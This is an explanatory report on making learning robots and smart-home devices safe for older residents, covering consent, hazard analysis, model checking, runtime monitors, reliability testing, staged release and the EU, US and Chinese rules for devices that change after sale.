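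Permission should come from the resident wherever possible. The ability to decide varies with the decision and the time of day, so a woman who can't manage her bank account may still be able to say how warm she likes her bedroom. If she can't decide, a relative's signature isn't automatically valid. In England and Wales, for example, next of kin have no general legal power to consent for an adult, although an attorney she appointed earlier may be able to. A care home that would save money by keeping rooms cooler has a conflict of interest and shouldn't decide alone.

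A resident's refusal should override anyone else's permission. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, researchers studying adults who can't consent must generally stop if the person appears to object, even if only by showing signs of resistance. The same rule would suit exploratory actions in homes. If a man with dementia turns his face away from the spoon, the robot should withdraw it, whatever his daughter agreed to that morning. Visitors and care workers also come within the robot's reach without having agreed to anything, so experiments that need consent should pause when they arrive.

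People won't always answer the system's questions, so the designer has to choose in advance what it does when they don't. An armchair that gets no answer can stay where it is. Leaving a drawer open at shin height is hazardous, but closing it could trap a hand, so the cabinet might light up the drawer and repeat its question until somebody comes.

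## How can such a system be tested and monitored when it keeps changing?

People can agree to an experiment only if someone can tell them how risky it is, and a risk assessment from last month may no longer hold for a device that keeps learning. For example, a controller might learn how bright to make the lights in the flat of an 86-year-old woman who uses a walking frame. Its maker has to find the dangers before installing it, then check again whenever it changes.

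### From a hazard to a monitor

Engineers start by identifying the possible harm. In *Physical AI* (2026), a hazard record lists who or what is at risk, the conditions that trigger the harm, the signals a sensor could detect and how severe the result could be. The engineers then turn each record into something they can build and check.

| Step | What the engineers write for the corridor |
|---|---|
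| Hazard | The resident falls in the dark on her way to the bathroom |
| Requirement | She has enough light on the whole route whenever she is out of bed at night |
| Constraint | At least 50 lux at floor level from one second after she leaves the bed until she is back in it |
| Test | A tester gets out of bed 300 times, sometimes with the network down, a blown bulb or a suitcase on the mattress |
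| Runtime monitor | If the bed is empty and the corridor stays below 50 lux for more than a second, a battery lamp turns on and the carer gets a message |

Lux is a unit for the light that falls on a surface, and the figure of 50 lux is only an example. A runtime monitor is a program that checks the system during use and reports or reacts when the system breaks a stated requirement. This monitor reads a light sensor instead of the lamp's commands, because a lamp with a blown bulb still accepts commands.

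A common way to find such hazards is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Engineers draw each controller, the commands it sends and the feedback it receives. They then ask how each command could cause harm by never arriving, arriving at the wrong moment or stopping too soon. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains that the method can reveal accidents in which every part works correctly but the parts interact badly. For example, if someone leaves a suitcase on the bed, the bed sensor correctly detects weight and the controller keeps the lamp off, as it should for a sleeping resident. *The Dilemma of Decision-Making in the Real World* (2024) applied STPA to the actions of people using a patient-recovery robot, because older adults with memory loss or limited mobility may move or speak in unexpected ways.

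*Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) applies another method to MIRAS, a robotic walking frame that helps people in elderly care centres stand up, walk and sit down. The analyst combines each condition the robot relies on with guide words such as "no", "late" and "other than". For example, the battery must have enough charge to help the patient stand and later sit. Applying "no" to this condition gives a case where the robot starts lifting on a low battery, stops halfway and lets the patient fall. The remedy was to calculate the worst-case power use beforehand and rely on the lowest estimate of the remaining charge.

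The analyst considered 993 deviations in MIRAS's tasks and messages and found 16 hazards in less than half a month of work. MIRAS could also learn profiles, and one recommendation was that a person validate the standing-up profile. That is a good rule for any learning device that moves people, because someone checks what it has learned before the device moves a patient.

Neither method finds every hazard, as both *Physical AI* and Guiochet acknowledge. A missed hazard may also never be tested for, because BSI's *ISO/TR 23482-1*, a guide to testing personal care robots, lets the maker choose tests based on its own risk assessment.

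### Checking every order of events

Some faults appear only when events happen in an unlucky order. A model checker is a program that explores every state a model of the system can reach and looks for one that breaks a rule. Suppose the flat has three automatic routines:

- When the resident gets out of bed, the corridor lamp turns on.
- At 1 a.m., the corridor night light turns off.
- After ten minutes without motion in the corridor, the lamp turns off.

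The rule is that she must never be in the corridor with both lights off. The model records whether she is in the bed, corridor or bathroom and whether each light is on, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 states, one of them forbidden. The checker tries every possible next event from each state and finds this path:

| Time | Event | Corridor lamp | Night light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00:50 | She is asleep | Off | On |
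| 01:00 | The night light's routine runs | Off | Off |
| 02:10 | She gets up | On | Off |
| 02:11 | She goes into the bathroom | On | Off |
| 02:21 | Ten minutes pass without motion in the corridor | Off | Off |
| 02:25 | She steps back into the corridor | Off | Off |

A tester who went to the bathroom and back in five minutes would have missed the fault. Keeping the lamp on until the resident is back in bed fixes it.

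*Knox* (Menezes, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar fault, in which three routines leave an outdoor camera without light at 1 a.m. Real homes are much harder to check, partly because routines can overlap. Seven routines of seven commands each can interleave in about 7 × 10³⁶ ways. The paper's program, also called Knox, checks each combination of points the routines could have reached, about two million in this case, and assumes the worst about any device whose state is uncertain. This produces some false alarms. In small tests where the team could also check every order, Knox missed no violations and less than 4% of its warnings were false.

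Knox assumes that devices never fail and that only commands change their state, so it doesn't account for blown bulbs or people using wall switches. Its rules also can't refer to time, so they can't require something to happen "within one second". The team tested it on simulated homes, including a seven-device room in Home Assistant. Despite these limits, it offers more than households get today. Menezes and colleagues quote Google describing its own home routines as "for convenience only, not safety- or security-critical use cases".

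Routines are short lists of commands, but a learned policy may be a neural network too large to check completely. Engineers can instead model a policy that can choose any action the safety filter permits. If the filter keeps the lamp on whenever the bed is empty, and the checker finds no dark corridor, whatever the policy chooses, the result also covers policies the controller hasn't learned yet, as long as the bed sensor is right.

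### Model checking for care robots

Webster, Dixon and colleagues (2016), in *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification*, checked the 31 fixed decision rules of Care-O-bot, a robot with an arm and a tray. The robot worked in the University of Hertfordshire's Robot House, a three-bedroom house with more than 50 sensors. The team checked four properties, such as whether the robot would eventually go to the kitchen when told to.

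The answer depends on what the resident can do in the model, so the team tried four versions. The simplest gave the resident six choices an hour. The second replayed a log of a real person living in the house for about four and a half days, but the checker could handle only the first 21 hours. The third let the resident choose among 26 activities, and the fourth among 133 combinations of overlapping activities, such as eating and taking medicine. The largest model had about 4.6 million states.

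The checker found no errors in any version, but the team assumed perfect sensors, and four properties are a small part of what a care robot must get right. The medicine property required only that the robot register at 5 p.m. that a dose was due, not that the resident took it. The rules also didn't change through learning. If a robot learned new rules of this kind, its maker could repeat the check before the robot used them, since checking even the largest model took less than 15 minutes per property on a laptop.

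Checkers can also find mistakes in the requirements themselves. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, examined rules for ALMI, a prototype robot that helps a person with mild impairments to cook and calls for help in an emergency. Two of the rules were:

- After a smoke alarm, call emergency support within two minutes.
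- If someone is on the floor, call within four minutes. If the person doesn't agree to a call, don't make one during that time.

These rules conflict if someone falls and refuses help, and then the smoke alarm goes off. Worse, the second rule would stop the robot from ever calling for an unconscious person, who needs help most but can't agree to a call. The researchers shortened the ban on calling to one minute and applied it only to people who respond. The robot therefore needs a new ability to detect whether someone is responsive, such as by asking "Are you okay?" and recognising that nobody has answered.

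Another check found that the robot in a proposed design would finish fetching ingredients before it dealt with a fall, so it would call for help after the four-minute limit. Programmers can also fail to carry corrections into the software. Calinescu and colleagues describe a runtime check that blocks the call unless the person agrees. A programmer who followed that wording literally would bring back the earlier fault, because an unconscious person can't agree. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024) lists 39 rules and eight exceptions for ALMI. The 39 rules form 741 pairs, too many to compare reliably by eye.

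### Residents imitated by a language model

A checker explores only the behaviour that someone put in the model. *From Ideal to Real* (Li, Ban and colleagues, 2026) instead used language models to supply the resident's behaviour. It adapted fuzzing, which feeds a program many varied inputs to find ones that make it fail.

The team tested one simulated room and no real homes. The room had a heater, air conditioner, humidifier, vent, window, television and coffee machine, with outdoor weather from station records for 2018 to 2023. Every 30 simulated minutes, a language model received the time, the temperature and humidity, and the state of each device, then chose new settings to make the room comfortable. A program checked ten rules every minute.

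Without a simulated resident, the room broke four rules, which covered heating in the cold, ventilation in damp air, and the permitted ranges of temperature and humidity. With a simulated resident, it broke all ten rules more often. The most frequent violations involved the two ranges and a rule that the window must be closed when everyone is out, which a person could easily break by forgetting to close it.

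These results show that a home can stay within its rules until somebody starts using the controls. The study didn't compare the language models' choices with those of real residents, so it can't show that the models behaved like people. Some violations may have come from confusion, since the sample answer that the researchers gave the models to imitate puts the room at 0 °C in one sentence and 16 °C in another. The study also didn't test random button presses, so it can't show that imitating a resident finds more faults than they would.

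The three models, two versions of Vicuna and one of Llama 2, were also several years old. Current models might answer more coherently, but imitating a healthy adult would still be the wrong test for many homes. The rules allowed any temperature from 16 to 32 °C, so a frail person could spend a night at 16.5 °C without a violation. A more useful simulated resident might forget why the heater is on, nap in the armchair instead of the bed, or lie on the floor without pressing anything. Li and colleagues plan to add more rooms, as well as light and smoke.

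### What harm-free hours can prove

Tests in real homes can reveal dangers that nobody thought to model, but it takes an enormous number of hours to show that a serious harm is rare. If harms happen independently at a constant rate, then:

chance of no harm in n hours = e^(−rate × n)

The 95% upper bound is the harm rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no harm. Setting that chance, e^(−rate × n), equal to 0.05 gives rate × n = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3, so the upper bound is about 3/n.

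| Harm-free record | Hours | Upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|---|
| One home for 30 days | 720 | One harm every 10 days |
| One home for a year | 8,760 | Three harms a year |
| 100 homes for a year | 876,000 | One harm per home every 33 years |
| 1,000 robots for 125 days | 3,000,000 | One harm per million hours |

Supporting a claim of fewer than one serious harm per million hours takes three million hours of testing without a serious harm. If one occurs during the test, the total rises to about 4.7 million hours. Even at a rate of one per million hours, 10,000 robots running continuously would seriously harm about 88 people a year.

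Only hours when a robot could hurt someone should count. If each of the 1,000 robots is active for two hours a day and charging the rest of the time, the test takes more than four years instead of 125 days. The same rule works when counting attempts instead of hours. If the corridor lights pass all 300 tests, up to 1% of trips could still be dark, or about seven trips a year for someone who gets up twice a night.

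The formula also treats the hours as independent, but 1,000 robots with the same software may share the same fault. A summer trial gives little evidence of how any of them will behave when residents wear thick dressing gowns in winter. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) allows for such dependence between runs. Other assumptions can also change how much testing is required. In an example from *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), one set of statistical assumptions required software to handle 4,602 requests without failure, whereas a more cautious approach required between 46,861 and 51,882.

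### What an update does to the evidence

Three million hours with one policy don't prove that the next policy is equally safe. If the maker updates 1,000 robots every 30 days, each version runs for at most 720,000 hours, so even a record without harm can rule out only rates above one harm per 240,000 hours. If each robot learns separately and changes its policy every night, each version runs for only 24 hours. By the same formula, a day without harm rules out only rates above one harm every eight hours.

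That is too pessimistic for most small changes, but a small change in a neural network can still produce a very different action in a particular situation. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) quotes a recommendation that equipment at the two highest safety levels have a million operating hours, at least two years' experience and detailed records of even minor changes. These records would be very long for a policy that changes every night.

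After a harm and a repair, the maker can either restart the count at zero or keep the failure and the earlier successes in the count and assume that the repair changed nothing. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments* cites work from 1997 showing that the second method is more conservative. If the harm came after 500,000 hours, a new count would need another three million hours, while the combined count would need about 4.2 million more. With the simple formula, the new count needs more hours if the harm comes later than about 1.7 million hours, so the maker should use whichever method requires more testing.

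An unchanged safety filter can keep part of the evidence, because somebody gets hurt only if the policy proposes a dangerous action and the filter misses it:

harm rate = rate of dangerous proposals × share that the filter misses

If the policy makes one dangerous proposal per 1,000 hours and the filter misses one in 1,000 of them, the result is one harm per million hours. An updated policy that makes ten times as many dangerous proposals raises this to one per 100,000 hours, even if the filter's miss rate stays the same. The miss rate may also change, since the new policy may propose actions that the old one never did. Verifying the filter against every action it might receive is therefore worth more than a long record of safe operation with one policy.

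Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, discuss how to combine verification with a record of use. Suppose engineers are 90% confident that the filter has no dangerous faults, and that a faulty one would fail about once in 100,000 hours. After 200,000 hours without a failure, their confidence should rise to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × e⁻²), or 98.5%. This confidence still holds after a policy update, but it covers only the hazards in the filter's rules, and a new camera or a faster motor would weaken it. The initial 90% is a judgement, and the paper proposes experiments to check whether such judgements are sound.

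### Letting the device act in stages

Staged release limits what a new policy can do while evidence about it is scarce. *Automation of Smart Homes with Multiple Rule Sources* (Hoffner and Kaufman, 2024) describes a pilot system that provides a working model for the suggestion stage. Its software learns rules from residents' habits but submits them as recommendations, and a rule administrator checks them against existing rules.

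| Stage | What the light controller does | Documented example | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observing | Records what it would have done | MavHome's first student lived with sensors and no automation | Her reaction to a light level she has never experienced |
| Suggesting | Asks a carer to approve a setting | Hoffner and Kaufman's pilot system | Whether the carer reads a suggestion before approving it |
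| Acting under supervision | Changes the lights while a carer is there | Experts took over from Physical Intelligence's robots by remote control | Problems at night, after the carer has gone home |
| Acting alone | Works within fixed limits at all hours | A learning controller heated an Indiana town house for about a month | Harms too rare for a short trial |

The examples come from different systems, and MavHome observed first partly because its sensors weren't ready. For learning devices in homes, a full sequence of stages with a test between them appears to be only a proposal. The tests would need more than a run of quiet nights, since a controller that makes a mistake on about one night in ten could still go 30 nights without one. The maker should also test the controller with deliberate faults, such as a dead sensor, before letting it move up a stage. The controller should go back to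 observing after a major update or when the resident comes home from hospital.

### Versions, monitors and records

A maker can separate learning from acting by freezing the version in the home for, say, three months. Meanwhile, a copy learns from the records and replaces the old version only after passing the same tests. NEO, the household humanoid from 1X, already works roughly this way, because 1X trains it centrally and sends updates to homes.

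The device should also keep its previous version so that it can restore it without an internet connection if a monitor detects a problem. Rollback is common in other software, but using it as a safeguard for a learning home robot appears to be only a proposal. A rollback can also surprise a resident, as an update can.

Rule checks have run in at least one occupied home, the campus apartment where ARBITER checked MavHome's commands for two weeks. More detailed monitors are mostly designs or prototypes. *Clinical Pathways as Safety Specifications for Physical AI in Hospital Wards* (Franchini, Mallardi and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that compares a patient's care with limits that clinicians set and the robot can't alter. Each alert names the broken rule and scores severity and confidence separately, which helps a nurse tell a serious but doubtful alarm from a minor but certain one. In the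 researchers' example, a blood pressure reading of 152, when the allowed range is 110 to 140, scores −12 for severity and 0.94 for confidence.

The design has not been used on a ward, and the example day is invented. The example also shows how hard it is to label the cause of an event. The monitor classes an unscheduled opening of the pill dispenser as tampering, but a confused patient reaching for a second dose would look the same. Locking the dispenser is sensible in both cases, but only tampering calls for a search for an intruder.

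Other monitors check sequences of actions. *RoboSafe* (2025) keeps a short record of a robot's recent actions and tests it against rules about time and order, which could catch a hob that has stayed on too long. But a monitor that shares the robot's battery stops working if the battery dies. For MIRAS, Guiochet recommended a regular signal from the robot to the medical staff's control panel, with an alarm if the signal stops.

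The device's log should record the software version, sensor readings, the action the policy proposed, any change the filter made and any override. When the software chooses an exploratory action, it should mark the action as exploratory and record the probability of that choice. If 1,000 lighting decisions, 50 of them exploratory, led to 20 complaints, the overall rate would be 2%, which looks harmless. But if six of those complaints followed exploratory actions, the rate would be 12% for experiments and about 1.5% for everything else. For home devices, logs that mark exploratory actions appear to be only a proposal. They would need strict limits on access because they also record when someone sleeps and uses the bathroom.

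Public incident collections, including the AI Incident Database and the OECD's, get their entries on humanoid robots largely from news coverage, which won't include a near-fall in a dark corridor. Makers would need to collect reports of such near misses from residents and carers, match them to the logs and pause the same experiment in every home while they investigate. A carer should be able to report a near miss by phone in a minute or two, without having to work out whether the lamp, the software or the rug caused it.

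## What do safety standards and law require of a device that learns after sale?

A maker that logs its robot's experiments and pauses them all after a near miss is probably doing more than the law requires. Most product-safety rules assume that a machine is finished when it leaves the factory. The maker assesses the risks once, before sale, and must reassess them only if somebody alters the machine. A robot that learns in a customer's home keeps changing without anyone altering it.

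### The standard for care robots

ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), usually called ISO 13482, is the main international safety standard for robots that help people in daily life. It covers mobile servant robots, physical assistant robots and robots that carry people. It excludes toys, flying robots, industrial robots, medical devices and robots that travel faster than 20 km/h.

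For each hazard, the maker works through three kinds of safety measure in a fixed order. If a robot's gripper could crush a finger, the maker should first try to design the danger out, for example by fitting a motor too weak to crush one. If the task needs a strong grip, the maker adds protection, such as a sensor that opens the gripper. A warning in the manual comes last. A robot's learning to avoid fingers can't count as designing the danger out, because the motor could still crush one.

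The standard leaves much of the rest to the maker's risk assessment, including how hard the robot may bump into someone. ISO acknowledged in 2014 that there were no exhaustive, internationally recognised data on pain or injury from impacts. Following the standard is voluntary, but if the EU formally cites a standard, its authorities presume that a product built to it meets the matching legal requirements.

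ISO is replacing the 2014 text. BSI's *Robotics* explains that the first edition came out when few service robots were in use, so it did not adequately cover the hazards of each type. ISO registered the final draft of the new edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, for a formal vote in July 2025, but it was still awaiting approval in June 2026. An earlier draft, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), has sections on autonomous decisions and on limits to the space a robot may work in, but none of its headings mentions learning or software updates.

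### Should the standard set the limits?

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, thinks the revision postpones the hardest problem. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), Lee argues that safety depends on how the robot and the person change each other's behaviour. For example, a woman who gets used to a robot handing her a cup may start reaching towards its arm, and the robot must then operate safely around a hand that was never there before. Lee objects that makers are asked to identify such hazards, but the standard has no binding criteria, test methods or enforcement for them.

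The magazine's introduction to the interview goes too far in stating that the update sets no limits and proposes no testing methods. The 2024 draft has a mandatory annex on how well safety functions must perform, and example tests for braking distance and for boarding a lift. ISO had already published a separate guide to test methods for the existing standard (ISO, 2020). But these headings concern the machine, and none covers how a resident's behaviour changes after a month of living with it, so Lee's own, narrower criticism still holds. The point about enforcement is weaker, since enforcing rules is a job for governments.

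There is a good case for leaving numerical limits to risk assessment. A single force limit would have to suit both a soft robot that fetches socks and a machine that lifts someone out of the bath, but a limit low enough for a toddler's face would prevent the machine from lifting anyone. A committee that takes 12 years to revise a standard also can't set limits for each new task as it appears.

But makers have a commercial interest in generous assessments, and Lee points out that any threshold assumes a particular body and way of walking. Older people, often the main intended users, are not systematically represented in the groups that write the standard. A compromise would let each maker choose its limits but require it to publish them, state who took part in the tests, and repeat the tests when the policy changes.

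Humanoid robots need further rules because most of them stay upright only by constantly adjusting their balance. Cutting the power, the usual emergency stop, can make the robot fall on someone. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) describes ISO's work on standards for industrial robots that balance in this way. Werner's *Global Initiative Plans ISO Safety Standards for Humanoid Robots* reports that an ISO initiative focused on workplaces and public settings brought 40 to 50 experts to Barcelona. The ISO projects don't focus on private homes. A study group at the engineering body IEEE published its own framework for humanoid standards in September 2025 (Oitzman, 2025, *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards*).

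### Europe's rule on task and movement space

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, comes closest to a law on learning machines. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It has special rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with some autonomy:

- The control system must not make the machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space".
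- People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.
- Software that performs a safety function must record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.
- Where relevant, the machine must communicate to its operators what it is going to do and why.

Some rules for all machines also affect learning. Neither the machine nor its operator may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, and the regulation explicitly applies this to the learning phase. Nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once it has received a stop command, which would rule out the unreliable stop button in Orseau and Armstrong's proof. If current technology can't fully meet a requirement, the maker must get as close as possible.

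The first special rule could restrict the robot tightly or hardly at all, depending on how the maker defines its task. If the maker defines it as carrying crockery between the table, the sink and the cupboards, with the arm never moving faster than 0.2 m/s, the rule lets the robot learn a better grip on a mug but not start carrying hot pans. If the maker instead writes "household tasks in any room", the rule excludes very little.

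A broader definition gives the maker more to assess, because the risk assessment has to cover everything within it. That includes hazards the maker can foresee, at the time of sale, as an intended result of the machine's learning. Lee doubts that a useful household humanoid can have narrow limits, since it has to cope with visitors, pets and clutter. If Lee is right, makers will choose broad definitions and then struggle to assess all the risks they cover.

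Planned learning doesn't normally require a new assessment. The regulation defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the maker did not foresee or plan, that creates or increases a risk, and that calls for certain extra protective measures. So a maker that planned for its robot to learn new routes through a kitchen would normally rely on the assessment it made before the robot had seen that kitchen.

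The regulation requires an outside body to check a system with self-evolving behaviour if it uses machine learning to ensure a safety function. One example is a detector that keeps learning to recognise children and stops the arm when one comes near. The requirement doesn't apply if a fixed safety filter stops the arm and the learned policy only decides how to stack plates. This gives makers a reason to keep machine learning out of the safety system, which is good engineering, but the rule then doesn't require anyone outside the company to examine the policy that moves the arm.

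### Which devices the rule covers

The EU regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". According to Cristal Standards (2025), a compliance blog, the term may cover more than engineers expect. It could mean only machines that learn while in use, in which case the special rules might not apply to a robot like NEO, which 1X trains centrally and updates. It could also include any behaviour that came from machine learning, even if the maker froze the network before sale.

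The regulation also excludes household appliances for domestic use if EU electrical or radio rules cover them, again without defining "household appliances". It still covers motorised furniture, which would include the cabinet with moving drawers that Lee, Seo and colleagues showed to older people. A humanoid that washes dishes is harder to classify. Its maker could argue that it is a household appliance, though it could hurt someone in far more ways than a dishwasher could.

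Most learning thermostats and lamps fall outside the Machinery Regulation. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, covers consumer product risks that no more specific law addresses. It requires makers to consider a product's learning functions and the risks to older people, children and people with disabilities, but it sets no minimum bedroom temperature and no limits on a thermostat's experiments.

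Even when a machine is clearly covered, the duty to communicate its planned actions is owed only to operators, the people who install, run, clean, maintain or move it. If a carer runs a feeding robot, the man it feeds may not count as an operator, although he most needs a warning that the spoon is coming.

### How the AI Act applies after the 2026 amendment

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, would have applied a second set of requirements to some of these machines. Since 27 July 2026, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has exempted machinery from most of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

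The European Parliament had also wanted to remove other regulated products, including medical devices, from the AI Act. It argued that two layers of rules would duplicate work, according to *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (Caroli, 2026). In the end, only machinery was removed from the act.

Several requirements that the Commission must carry over would help people who live with a learning robot. Makers would have to monitor products after sale, report serious incidents, and limit feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs shape the data it later learns from. The woman who stays in bed because ACHE's dim corridor frightens her would be in such a loop.

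However, these duties will apply only to high-risk systems, and AI in a product counts as high-risk only if the law also requires an outside check of the product. A maker may avoid both the duties and the check by keeping learning out of the product's safety functions. Under the amendment, a maker can't escape the definition of a safety component by calling its software a convenience feature if a failure would endanger someone's health. A heating controller in a frail person's bedroom could therefore be a safety component, but it wouldn't be high-risk unless some law required an outside check of the product.

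### Who pays for a learned mistake

The EU's new Product Liability Directive addresses learning more clearly than the EU's safety rules do. It applies to products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product. When deciding whether a product was defective, a court must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning after sale.

A maker can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably didn't exist at the time of sale. The directive removes this defence if the defect came from software or updates within the maker's control. Its preamble states that a maker who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. This addresses the possible argument that a maker doesn't control what a robot learns by itself in a kitchen.

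An injured person can ask a court to order the maker to disclose evidence, and the court presumes a defect if the maker refuses. This matters because the Machinery Regulation makes the decision records it requires available only to authorities checking compliance. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. It does not cover a winter of poor sleep caused by a heating controller's experiments, unless the cold made the person ill.

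### When a care robot becomes a medical device

In both the EU and the US, a device's legal status depends largely on what its maker intends it for, as shown by its labels, instructions and advertising. A robot sold to carry laundry isn't a medical device, but the same robot may be one if the maker sells it to help someone with a disability stand up. EU law counts devices that compensate for a disability as medical devices, and US rules count powered patient lifts. The maker therefore partly chooses which rules apply. If a care home uses a laundry robot to steady a resident, nobody has assessed the robot for that use.

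US law has the most developed system for products that change after approval. Since 2022 it has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with a device. Under guidance the FDA finalised in 2024 for devices with AI software, the plan has three parts. Suppose the device is a powered frame that helps patients stand and learns how fast to lift each one.

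| Part of the plan | What the maker might write for the frame |
|---|---|
| Description of changes | Lifting speed may vary between 5 and 10 cm/s for each patient |
| Method for making and testing them | Each new speed must pass 200 simulated lifts, and the frame returns to its old speed if one fails |
| Assessment of their effects | A slower lift may tire a patient's legs, so the frame pauses if the knees start to bend |

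The numbers are only examples. The manufacturer may make the listed changes without a new application, and the plan may allow the software to make them automatically or differently for each patient. The plan cannot give the frame a new purpose, such as lifting people off the floor. A significant change outside the plan needs a new application.

A plan of this kind makes learning lawful by restricting it to changes the maker could describe and test in advance. This works well for learning a lifting speed, but much less well for a humanoid that might learn hundreds of tasks.

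Under a similar rule in the AI Act, changes to a high-risk system that keeps learning don't count as substantial modifications if the maker specified and documented them at the first assessment. That rule isn't among the provisions the Commission must carry over for machinery. Household robots will keep the looser test, which requires only that the maker foresaw or planned the change.

### Household robots in the United States and China

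Ordinary household robots don't need federal approval before sale in the US. Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, a company must report promptly, generally within 24 hours, once it has information suggesting that a product has a defect that could cause substantial harm. This duty has no provisions specific to devices that learn after sale.

Injured people rely mainly on state liability law, which the lawyer writing on Mondaq thinks fits learning robots badly. A claim for defective design depends on whether the design was unreasonably dangerous, but it is hard to say what a robot's design is if its behaviour has changed since purchase. The lawyer expects claims that the maker failed to warn buyers to be the easiest to bring. Insurance coverage is also unclear, because makers' usual policies weren't written for products whose behaviour changes after sale. These problems matter less for robots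 that change only through the maker's updates, because an expert can examine each version.

China has adopted ISO 13482:2014 as a voluntary national standard, GB/T 36530-2018. Its Civil Code requires producers to act on defects they discover after sale, for example by warning buyers or recalling the product. Under the 2018 text of its Product Quality Law, a producer isn't liable if it can prove that the defect didn't exist when the product entered circulation. The maker of a learning robot could claim that a dangerous habit developed later. The injured person could reply that the robot's ability to develop such a habit was a defect present from the start. The EU directive supports the injured person on this point, whereas the Chinese text doesn't resolve it.

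### A new route through the kitchen

Suppose a household robot carries pans from the hob to the sink. It learns that passing behind a chair instead of going round the table saves six seconds, and one night it updates its policy to go that way. An 84-year-old woman sits in that chair at breakfast and sometimes pushes it back without looking. The new route keeps the robot within its speed limit, its defined task and its defined movement space.

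| Place | Before sale | When the robot learns the route | If the pan burns her |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, from 20 January 2027, if the robot counts as machinery | The maker defines the task and movement space and assesses foreseeable learning | The robot must stay within that space, and the change must not create a hazardous situation | The maker can't easily blame learning after sale |
| US | No federal approval for an ordinary household robot | No specific duty until the maker has information about a serious defect | State liability law, with doubt about what the "design" was |
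| China | The standard based on ISO 13482 is optional | The producer must act on defects it discovers | The producer may argue that the defect arose after sale |

The EU rule is the strictest, since it forbids a change that could lead to a hazardous situation. But it doesn't specify who must decide whether the robot's new route is such a change, or which test the policy must pass before the robot uses it. None of the general rules in the three places requires a check after a device learns a behavior and before it acts on it. The FDA's change plans require one, but only for medical devices.

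Makers can reasonably say that they can't send an engineer to 10,000 kitchens every morning, but they could have each robot test the new policy overnight in simulated scenes, including one in which somebody pushes back a chair.

The AI Act requires informed consent from people who take part in real-world tests of some high-risk systems before those systems go on sale. This requirement doesn't cover people around a robot that experiments after it has been sold.
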